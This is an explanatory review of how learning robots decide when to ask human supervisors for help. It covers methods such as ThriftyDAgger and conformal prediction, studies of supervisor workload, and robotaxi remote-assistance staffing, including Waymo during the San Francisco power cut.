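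In the three tasks, a humanoid had to walk without falling, a four-legged robot had to do the same, and a robotic hand had to move a cube into a target position without dropping it. A robot that falls or drops the cube stays idle until a supervisor resets it, which takes five steps. A supervisor can also take control of a working robot for at least five steps.

At every step, the allocation rule does the following:

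1. It gives each robot a priority score.
2. It leaves supervisors in place if they have not completed their minimum time, or if their robot still has a high score.
3. It sends each free supervisor to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
4. It sends nobody to a robot with a score of zero, even if a supervisor is free.

The best scoring method, C.U.R. (for constraint, uncertainty and risk), puts failed robots first. Next come robots whose networks give conflicting outputs, then robots that a separate network predicts will probably fail. For the first 250 to 2,500 steps, however, failed robots get no priority. Resetting a robot helps little while the policy is so poor that the robot will soon fail again, so supervisors spend this time teaching the others.

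Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation by its return on human effort:

return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping),

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. Apart from the 1, which prevents division by zero, this is the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per supervisor. In the simulations, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the unit of time was 100 steps. If ten supervisors each helped for 5,000 steps and the fleet completed 1,000 tasks, the return would be 0.1 × 1,000 / 501, or about 0.2.

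The formula does not count time on call. If a company hired ten more supervisors and never used them, M and the return would both double. The measure works for comparing ways to allocate a fixed staff, but not for deciding how large the staff should be.

C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods tested, and its fleet completed the most tasks during training on all three problems. After training, the researchers ran each policy for another 10,000 steps, in which supervisors only reset robots that had failed. Each cell gives the fleet's completed tasks, then its resets.

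| How the policy learned | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Help given at random | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
| Help when networks disagree | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
| The supervisor's own policy | 894 / 115 | 293 / 1 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

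For the humanoids trained with C.U.R., 289 resets of five steps each would keep one supervisor busy about 14% of the time. The policy trained only on recordings completed no tasks and would have needed six supervisors working continuously. It had received extra recordings to match the amount of help C.U.R. used, so the difference came from live help in situations the robots had reached themselves.

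Help given at random often taught the robots more than help given when their networks disagreed. The amount of help may partly explain this, because the researchers matched the random method's amount to C.U.R.'s, while the disagreement gate determined its own. But random help also produced a better policy than C.U.R. for the hand, despite the matched amounts. On that task, the warning signs were better for directing immediate help than for choosing what to teach.

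The bottom row shows the limit set by the supervisor's skill. Even with the supervisor's policy controlling all 100 hands, the fleet dropped the cube 1,202 times, so more attention from this supervisor could not have prevented those failures.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. With one supervisor, the robots failed faster than it could reset them. On the two walking tasks, 25 and 50 supervisors gave almost the same results, and 10 gave the highest return. A minimum intervention length of five steps worked better than one step, which handed back control too early, or 20 or more, which wasted help on robots that no longer needed it.

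In these simulations, an uncertain robot continues to follow its own policy if all ten supervisors are busy, whereas a conservative imitator would have to stop and wait. The experiment therefore measures what a limited amount of help can achieve, not how much help a conservative imitator would request.

### Questions with several right answers

The researchers repeated the fleet experiment with four real robot arms that pushed a block, and served as the two human supervisors themselves. C.U.R. still came first, but only by a small margin. One reason they give is that people may choose any of several equally good pushes, and the robot's networks then disagree about which one to make.

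*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) introduces a gate for this problem, which it illustrates with a maze where a robot can pass above or below an obstacle. Networks trained on both routes may each pick a different one, and the high variance in their outputs then triggers an unnecessary query. A single network trained to predict one action instead averages the two routes and gets stuck at the fork.

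The method trains two models that each score every possible action, then compares the resulting probabilities. If both models give each of two routes a probability of one half, the probabilities match and the robot does not ask for help, just as a conservative imitator would not.

In a simulated cube-stacking task, 100 robots learned from ten scripted supervisors that followed four different policies. The new method had a return on human effort of 7.84, compared with 2.30 for a variance-based gate, and completed about 27 tasks, compared with 7 for the gate. When two people supervised four real robot arms, the new method's return was 4.5 times as high as that of the earlier methods.

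The better gate does not appear to have reduced the supervisors' workload in the cube-stacking task. For every method that used live help, the reported return is exactly the average reward divided by 100. If the units match those of the earlier fleet experiment, the formula gives this ratio only when all ten supervisors help at practically every step. The fleet would then have reached the 10% ceiling whichever gate it used. The gain would have come from what the robots learned from each intervention, and nobody would know how much more help they might have requested if there had been more supervisors.

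### Asking at a stated error rate

Designers can't tell from a variance limit of 0.05 how often a robot will make mistakes. With conformal prediction, a statistical method, they can instead choose an acceptable error rate and use examples to calculate the threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that use a language model to plan their next step.

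Suppose the designer wants the robot to choose correctly in at least 90% of cases. The method has four steps:

1. People label the correct next step in a set of calibration scenarios. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each scenario, the language model proposes four options, the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each.
3. The program finds a cut-off that the model's confidence in the correct option reaches in 361 of the 400 scenarios, slightly more than 90%.
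4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

For example, suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the values are 0.9 and 0.05, it takes the plastic bowl without asking.

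The guarantee requires that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and that people answer correctly. Unlike the conservative imitator's guarantee, it does not require a correct model. If a language model's confidence values are misleading, calibration sets a lower cut-off, so the robot asks more often but still meets its target.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the target would hold for the set they had. With 400 scenarios, this means aiming for roughly 93% to guarantee 90%, which makes the robot ask for help a little more often.

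For tasks with several steps, each calibration task's score is the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, so the error rate does not accumulate with each step. But this scoring also lowers the cut-off for every step, including the easy ones, so the model asks more questions.

In tests on simulated and real robots, the method met its targets with 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives. Some of the remaining questions come from ambiguous instructions, such as one that doesn't specify which of two bowls the person wants. A better model cannot resolve that ambiguity, so the query rate partly measures how clearly people express themselves.

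### When the demonstrator changes

Calibration scenarios go out of date if the demonstrator starts to behave differently. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adjusting the threshold during operation. Its method, ConformalDAgger, surrounds each predicted action with an interval that should contain the expert's action at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A wide interval signals uncertainty, so the robot asks for help when the width exceeds a set limit.

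Each answer from the expert changes the threshold q that determines the width:

new q = old q + (γ / p) × (e − ε).

Here ε is the target miss rate, e is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, γ sets the size of the adjustments, and p is the probability of getting an answer at that step. With a target of 10%, one miss widens the interval nine times as much as one hit narrows it, so the width is stable when one answer in ten is a miss. Dividing by p compensates for steps without an answer, so if the expert answers on one step in ten, each answer counts ten times as much.

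One test used a robot arm that had learned to wipe a line off a board with straight strokes of a sponge. The robot asked for little help while the expert kept to straight strokes. After the expert switched to a zigzag, the robot asked more often than one using EnsembleDAgger, but it also learned the new movement faster. The members of an ensemble trained on the old demonstrations should still agree in this case, because the board looks just as it did before.

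ConformalDAgger could also detect a change like the ban on discounts in the earlier example, but only if the expert keeps giving answers while the robot is confident. Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert sometimes intervenes without being asked, which requires somebody to watch the robot, as in human-gated control.

The guarantee on the miss rate also holds only in the long run, as the researchers acknowledge. If errors are at most 1, γ is 0.05 and answers arrive on one step in ten, their bound allows a deviation of 30/T from the target after T steps. With a target of 10%, the miss rate could still be as high as 25% after 200 steps. It takes 3,000 steps to reduce the possible deviation to one percentage point.

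### Rare disasters and ideal supervisors

Conformal methods could in principle certify a very low error rate, but they need more calibration scenarios as the permitted rate falls. With 400 scenarios, the lowest failure rate that Ren and colleagues' method could guarantee at 99% confidence is about 1.1%. For a stricter target, the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would require about 4.6 million labelled scenarios. At two minutes each, labelling them would take a person about 150,000 hours.

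An average error rate also gives all failures the same weight, whether the robot heats the wrong plastic bowl or starts a fire with the metal bowl. The designer cannot tell from a 90% success rate whether the other 10% includes disasters. Some of those failures are harmless because the person sees that none of the options is right and stops the robot.

The other gates have no stated error rate, so their query rates of around 10% can't be used to estimate how many queries a guarantee against disasters would require. A conservative imitator would probably ask more often, because a single plausible model that disagrees with the rest can trigger a query, however many others agree and even if it differs from them only in rare situations.

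However, a conservative imitator would avoid some of the questions these gates ask. Some gates ask for help when the demonstrator merely has several good options, and SafeDAgger's threshold was set to flag a fifth of the initial images, whether or not they were dangerous. The available measurement for a conservative imitator itself is the 487 queries in the simulated travel agency, but that problem is too small and orderly to settle how the two effects compare.

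Scripted supervisors also make every gate look less burdensome than it would be with people. They answer within the same step, and their answers don't get worse over a run. The fleet simulations assume that a supervisor understands each robot's situation perfectly and switches between robots instantly. A car travelling at 50 miles an hour covers about 670 metres in 30 seconds, so a driver who needed that long to take over would often do so after the danger had passed or the car had crashed.

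Human errors matter more when the target failure rate is lower. Suppose a robot asks for help in 40% of its tasks and people answer wrongly once in a thousand times. Their errors add at most 0.04 percentage points to the failure rate, which is negligible if the target is 10%. But that is up to 400 failures in a million tasks, which would make a target of one failure in a million unattainable.

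## Studies of human supervisors at work

Researchers have measured how long human supervisors take to understand a robot's situation and how often they give wrong answers. Some have also examined how demanding the work is. Researchers found early on that people who can do a task well may still be unable to tell a robot what it should have done.

### Labelling actions without seeing their effects

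In *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Laskey (2018) describes SHIV (Svm-based reduction in Human InterVention), which he and his colleagues developed to reduce queries to human supervisors. SHIV uses a statistical classifier to estimate which situations the training data cover, and the robot queries its supervisor only in other situations. In tests on simulated driving, simulated grasping and surgical needle insertion, SHIV needed up to 70% fewer queries than DAgger, but Laskey reports that people found the remaining queries hard to answer.

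In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students who knew robotics but not the learning algorithms train a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from the others in a cluster. Each student first demonstrated the task 20 times with a game controller, then trained the robot further in two ways. In one, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, the robot attempted the task 40 times, and the student watched each attempt at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done, as DAgger requires. Robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for robots trained partly on corrections.

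One reason may be that the robot's mistakes took it into situations where the right action was harder to learn. The students' corrections also seem to have been inaccurate. Five of them steered the robot through five runs each and then tried to reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. The correlation between their labels and their movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm, so the labels accounted for about 36% and 5% of the variation in the movements. Laskey's explanation is that someone steering sees the effect of each movement and adjusts the next one, while someone labelling a video gets no such feedback and may not notice that every label is too large or too small.

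The study covered one simple task and cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Unlike the labelling program, a conservative imitator carries out the demonstrator's answer, so she can see the result. But if it takes back control after a single step, she has little chance to adjust.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar difficulty in driving. In the original DAgger, control can pass at random between person and learner at every step, so the car does not always respond when the driver turns the wheel. Drivers may perceive this as lag and overcorrect. In a driving simulation, DAgger's learner became less stable in later rounds, when the person had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the person's labels had got worse, but did not measure this.

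A robot can also learn to recover from mistakes without asking about them. Like LazyDAgger, Laskey's DART method uses random disturbances to teach recovery, but it adds them while a person demonstrates. Four people used DART to teach robots to clear a path to a mustard bottle on a crowded shelf. Robots trained on 40 demonstrations each succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% when the demonstrations had no disturbances. Doubling the assumed error that sets the size of the disturbances reduced success to 72%, perhaps because the robot had become too hard to control.

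### Watching all the time

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) gives the person longer periods of control. The driver takes the wheel when the car seems to be heading for danger, steers it back to safety, and presses a button to return control. The learner trains on these recoveries and its initial demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In 5,000 samples of driving, the policy trained with HG-DAgger never hit a car or left the road. The DAgger policy hit a car once and left the road once, while the behaviour cloning policy hit a car once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little data to be conclusive.

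The arrangement required both an expert at a second steering wheel and a safety driver for one car. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

However, a designer could have people watch a robot for a while and then use their decisions to calibrate a robot-gated system, in which the robot itself triggers requests for help. HG-DAgger trains several networks and records how much their outputs differ each time the human driver takes over. It uses the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, a car that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it.

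*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) studied whether the supervisor's work decreases as a robot learns. In their system, Sirius, a person watches a robot arm assemble parts or pack coffee pods and takes over when it gets into trouble. Together, the person and the robot completed every task. Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, the person's share of the actions fell, and in the nut-assembly task the interventions became rarer and shorter.

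The time spent watching may still have grown. Each round lasted until the person had supplied a fixed number of actions, equal to a third of those in the initial demonstrations. If that number were 3,000, a round would last 10,000 actions when the person supplied 30% of them, and 30,000 when the person supplied 10%. The person would steer the same amount in both rounds but watch for three times as long. As the intervention share falls, the robot does more work per human action, but the person isn't freed to do anything else. Liu and colleagues recognise that the share is a simplistic measure of workload and that constant monitoring remains a burden.

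They also used only one operator for each task, and the share depends on the operator. In *I3L* (2026), three people each supervised 75 attempts by a robot that was learning to hang up mugs.

| Operator | Intervention share, first round | Cumulative share after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 14.7% |

All three shares fell, but the second operator initially intervened about twice as much as the others on the same task. A human-gated intervention rate therefore depends on the supervisor's skill and caution as well as the robot's ability.

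*ARMADA* (2025) reduces the need for people to watch constantly by having the robot detect its own failures. Over three rounds, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA required more intervention than Sirius in the first round, which left more room for improvement.

### Requests triggered by novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger requests human help when it detects either novelty or risk. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several networks, as EnsembleDAgger does. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal if it continues. Another network, trained on earlier successes and failures, makes this estimate.

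Risk is meant to catch familiar dangers that novelty can miss, such as the narrow ledge in the previous section. In one test, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The ring sometimes became wedged against the peg, and the networks might then agree on an action that did not free it. Risk also avoids a weakness of gates that compare the robot's action with the supervisor's. A large difference between the two actions may not matter while the gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

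To match the user's budget for requests, the program sets its thresholds using the situations the robot has already visited. With a budget of 1%, 1% of those situations lie above each threshold. The test for returning control is stricter, as in LazyDAgger. The robot's intended action must be close to the person's, and its risk must be below the median.

Hoque and colleagues trained robots on the ring task for 10,000 steps with a person at the keyboard. The human actions in the table exclude the 30 initial demonstrations.

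| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Successful training runs | Success alone after training | Success with help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

With a budget of 1%, the person still performed 42% of the steps, because the budget limits only how often the robot calls for help, and the average intervention lasted 49 steps. Under the burden formula, LazyDAgger demanded less of the supervisor than ThriftyDAgger however long a switch takes, but its robot learned less and often failed even with help.

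The extra human actions may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's success. Including the demonstrations, its robot learned from 56% more human actions than HG-DAgger's did. Both warning signs also contributed, since removing either one reduced the robot's success rate without human help to 49%. In a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52% of the time and HG-DAgger 56%.

Constant watching had an advantage during training. None of the 83 HG-DAgger runs failed, while ten of the 86 ThriftyDAgger runs did, even though a person was available whenever the robot asked for help. A failed run in a simulator does little harm, but a conservative imitator is meant for situations where even one failure may be unacceptable.

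In a physical test, a surgical robot had to thread a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Without help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, 10 with HG-DAgger and none with behaviour cloning. With help, it succeeded every time under both interactive methods, and each method used six interventions. The person took 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger. At roughly one action a second, that is less than a minute of steering in either case, but only HG-DAgger required someone to watch all 15 attempts.

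### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people, aged 18 to 37, to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests, participants played a card-matching memory game. When a chime sounded, they switched screens and helped the robots in the order of their requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game. Each participant tried all four methods in random order. The table gives averages per session.

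| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Human actions | 234 | 220 | 179 | 198 |
| Robot tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Seconds spent steering | 448 | 415 | 365 | 533 |
| Length of session in seconds | 613 | 610 | 626 | 793 |
| Pairs of cards found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 | No game |
| Idle steps per robot, out of 350 | 38 | 37 | 26 | Not reported |

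ThriftyDAgger had the best results on every measure of performance and effort, but supervising three robots still occupied the person for 58% of the session. HG-DAgger required the person's attention for the whole session and completed only about half as many tasks, probably because three robots are hard to watch at once.

The card game gives a rough idea of how much interruptions hinder other work. Participants had about 165 seconds free from steering with SafeDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 260 with ThriftyDAgger, and found 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs per free minute, respectively. Most of ThriftyDAgger's advantage came from leaving people more free time, and a smaller part from their playing faster. LazyDAgger interrupted people less than half as often as SafeDAgger, yet they played at about the same speed. With ten participants and large differences between them, the study is too small and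 varied to show how much an interruption slows people down beyond the time it takes.

The count of idle steps also excludes the time the person takes to respond. The simulator pauses until the person presses a key, so a robot counts as idle only while it waits for the person to finish helping another robot. In a real warehouse, the robot would also be idle during the switching time that the burden formula counts.

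### Workload scores

Many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) to measure how demanding the work feels, which time measurements do not show. The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Participants rate each scale after a task, often from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a heavier load. A lower performance score therefore means the person felt more successful. The Raw TLX is the plain average of the six scores, while a weighted version gives more importance to the scales that matter most in the task.

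Hoque and colleagues used only two workload ratings, mental demand and frustration, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated both lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to follow three robots at once with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they complained of making little progress in the game and of repeated requests for help in very similar situations. Low workload did not guarantee good results, because LazyDAgger's ratings were about as low as ThriftyDAgger's although its robots completed far fewer tasks.

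A query may also be unnecessary because the robot would have recovered by itself. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) checks this directly by replaying 40 randomly chosen moments twice each, once with human help and once without. A similar check could show the designer of a conservative imitator how much of the supervisor's effort improves results and how much only satisfies the guarantee.

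People still carry some of the workload when a robot takes over part of the steering. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a swarm of robots either directly or through a helper robot that herded the others. The swarm did not learn from them. Average workload on a 21-point NASA-TLX scale was 9.66 with the helper and 11.87 without it, a reduction of about a fifth. The paper suggests that the helper mainly reduced mental demand and effort, while people still had to follow the swarm and finish within the same time limit.

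Several recent studies apply the questionnaire to robot learning. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with HG-DAgger and Sirius. *BlenDAgger* (2026) had 14 people with little or no robotics experience correct a robot by two methods in two-hour sessions. The scores can depend on the order of the tests. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), everyone first controlled the robots directly, then used a system that called for help when needed, and finally used a fully automatic one, so practice or fatigue could have made the later systems seem easier or harder than they were.

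Another way to reduce the load is to divide the work between people. *HELP* (2026) describes two people supervising twelve robots. One only steers robots out of trouble, using a virtual-reality headset. The other stays near the robots, resets them and calls for a takeover when a robot looks likely to fail. The paper predicts that this will considerably lower the first person's mental workload, but the second person must still watch the robots.

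### Rare calls and frequent calls

A conservative imitator should query less often as it learns, so its supervisor's work differs from the work in most of these studies. In the card-game study, ThriftyDAgger's participants received a request about every 80 seconds, in sessions of about ten minutes. At one decision a second, a query rate of 0.1% means a request every 17 minutes, and 0.01% means one every 2.8 hours. The query theorems count the lower rate as a tenth of the burden and assume that the answers are just as good.

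People watching for rare events tend to respond more slowly and miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. An audible alarm helps because the person no longer has to notice the problem, but they still have to return to the task and understand it. Liu and colleagues measured an average reaction time of two seconds for an operator who was already watching the robot. Someone who was last called three hours ago would probably take longer.

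One person serving many robots would receive calls more often. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a single robot needed 21 to 45 seconds of help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. The paper calculates that ten such robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't give an upper limit on how many robots might call at once or how long they would wait.

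In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues point out that each intervention interrupts the supervisor's other work. In the card-game study, SafeDAgger made the most requests and received the most human actions, yet its robots completed the fewest tasks. The interruptions may have made people's help worse, or the robots may have asked at the wrong moments. Kelly and colleagues' explanation of DAgger's instability also suggests that frequent switching makes people's answers worse, though they did not test this directly.

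To separate these effects, an experiment would need to hold the robot's situations constant and vary only how often people are called. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) meets the first condition by showing every participant the same recorded run until they step in. But it allows only one intervention per mission, so it cannot show how people's answers change over many calls. Larger samples would also help, since Laskey's labelling study and the card-game study had ten participants each. People who volunteer for two hours may also behave differently from staff on a night shift.

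### What wrong and late answers do to the imitator

Random labeling mistakes need not do lasting damage to an ordinary learner. When Laskey and colleagues simulated a supervisor whose labels were random 30% of the time, the learner needed more data but eventually performed as well as with correct labels. The students' difficulty in matching their own movements could be more harmful, because if people consistently label a movement as smaller than it should be, more labels will not correct the error.

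A conservative imitator treats every answer as the demonstrator's true choice, so a single mistake can have a permanent effect. Suppose the sales representative never intends to give a client more than half off. Three models of her differ only in how often she makes such an offer: never, once in 1,000 emails, or once in 100. While all three are plausible, the lowest probability they give the offer is zero, so the program never makes it on its own. Then she clicks the wrong button and approves one. The first model gave that answer a probability of zero, so it is permanently ruled out. The lowest remaining probability is one in 1,000, so the program can now make the offer on its own about ten times in 10,000 emails.

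The safety theorem still holds in this case because it compares the program with the representative as she actually answers, including her mistakes. It therefore doesn't rule out the program copying those mistakes. But if no model in the class allows for mistakes, realizability fails, and one wrong click can eliminate the model that describes her best.

Models that allow for the supervisor's mistakes also learn more slowly, so they need more answers from her. Suppose two models predict opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If she never errs, one answer shows which model is right. If both models assume that she is wrong 10% of the time, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the right model by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. On average, it takes about 8 answers to multiply those odds by a million, or about 17 if she is wrong 20% of the time. If tiredness doubles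 her error rate from 10% to 20%, the program needs about twice as many answers, which may tire her further.

Late answers can also put errors into the training data. In Sirius, the robot took about 15 actions during the operator's two-second delay. Liu and colleagues assumed that these actions were poor and removed them from the training data, and the robot learned less well when the actions were left in. A conservative imitator would not take those actions, because it has to wait for an answer. But a car keeps moving while the program waits, and at 50 miles an hour it covers about 45 metres in two seconds. If the program records the driver's late answer as her response to the original situation, it may learn to turn 45 metres too early.

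The car must also do something while it waits. The designer can program it to brake, but the driver might never have braked there, and the guarantee does not cover an action that came from neither her nor a plausible model of her.

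## Robotaxis and software agents that call on people

Robotaxis and coding agents ask people for help while working. None of them is a conservative imitator in the formal sense, and no theorem limits what they may do. They also depend less strictly on human answers, since a robotaxi may reject the advice it gets and a programmer can switch off an agent's requests for permission. But their use so far shows how many people companies keep available to help, and what companies do when those people cannot keep up.

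Most of the figures come from companies that sell these systems and benefit if the systems seem to need little help. A system may make few requests because it is competent, or only because its designer set a high threshold for asking.

### How a robotaxi gets advice

Robotaxi companies call their queries to humans "remote assistance." When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way around it, it sends a request to a pool of human agents. Software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question, who answers or suggests a path and then returns to the pool. The car steers and brakes by itself throughout, and it can reject the suggestion.

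Waymo gave this description in February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. The published replies, beginning with one from the self-driving truck developer Aurora (2026), describe broadly similar arrangements. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla allows the most human control, since its operators may drive the car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

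The companies also plan for when nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars usually stop or slow down before they ask, and the company can send staff to a car that remote advice cannot get moving. An unanswered request therefore causes a delay rather than a crash, as long as the vehicle can stop safely where it is.

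Human advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, even though all seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Forty-three cars for each person on duty

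In its letter to the senator, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo (2026) said in a public statement that the 70 include its event response team, which deals with collisions, police and towing.

This ratio looks better than it is because it includes parked cars. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

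The same figures give an upper limit on the human time each ride uses. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. That is about 106 seconds of staff time per ride, including time agents spend waiting for requests. If each answer took ten seconds, the cars could receive at most about ten answers per ride on average. The true number could be far lower, since nobody outside the company knows how busy the agents are.

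Waymo declined to tell the senator how often its cars request human help, calling that rate and its official ratio of operators to vehicles confidential. The other six companies also declined to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo reported, without giving numbers, that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, and it expects staffing to change accordingly.

A count of requests would be hard to interpret. Waymo's cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed, so a high request rate would partly reflect a low threshold for asking. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question before an agent answers, so counting only the answers would omit any uncertainty that the car resolved while waiting. A conservative imitator could withdraw a request only if its models came to agree before the answer arrived.

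Definitions have caused confusion before. The original letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office mentioned an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. Markey's office called the discrepancy unexplained. The two figures may cover different events, and the operator's account is second-hand.

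Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", including the agent's time to review the scene. Transmission accounts for little of this, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. The average is much shorter than the 30-second handover in the first section's burden example, perhaps because agents wait at their desks for requests and need only answer a narrow question. However, Waymo measured it in normal operation, and an average can include some long waits.

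The other replies contain some evidence about how demand changes. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by 89%. But Motional did not publish the total, and the share would also have fallen if other requests had increased. Motional also trains on paths that its staff have reviewed, so human answers can reduce later requests, as in interactive imitation learning.

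Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will offer fewer robotaxis, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre. When it withdraws cars for this reason, human attention is what limits its service. Zoox did not disclose how often that happens.

Companies also have to keep people on call. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts to cover day and night. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes and a half-hour lunch, a total of 80 minutes a day. Such breaks make sense given the research on vigilance, but someone else has to cover them if the cars keep running.

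### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait at the intersection until they get an answer. The forum debate had raised the worry that many systems might stop and ask at once, and the power cut made this a practical problem.

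Waymo published its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), three days later. It wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited longer than usual and added to the congestion.

More detail emerged in filings with California's utilities regulator. Waymo (2026) answered the regulator's questions in January, and the city responded in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

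| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Some traffic signals are out, with no notable problems for the cars | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume | Waymo |
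| After 5:14 PM | A disabled Waymo car holds up an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 PM | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition, under which a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is almost two stops per vehicle and at least 53 hours in total. Waymo warned that some of these stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion, and that it could not always tell whether a car had needed its remote assistants. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car manually in the rest, which the city calculated could be as many as 64 cases.

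The backlog appears to have depended much more on the timing of the requests than on their daily total. Spread over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings are about 11 a minute. If each had required 30 seconds of an agent's time, they would have kept only five or six people busy. If they had all fallen within one hour, they would have needed 58 people. Two months later, Waymo put its worldwide staff of agents at about 70. Those agents also had to serve other cities, and some may not have been certified for this kind of request.

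Congestion may also have caused more congestion. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Freeing them could require people to move certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately. An assistant could then answer a car's request correctly without getting the car moving.

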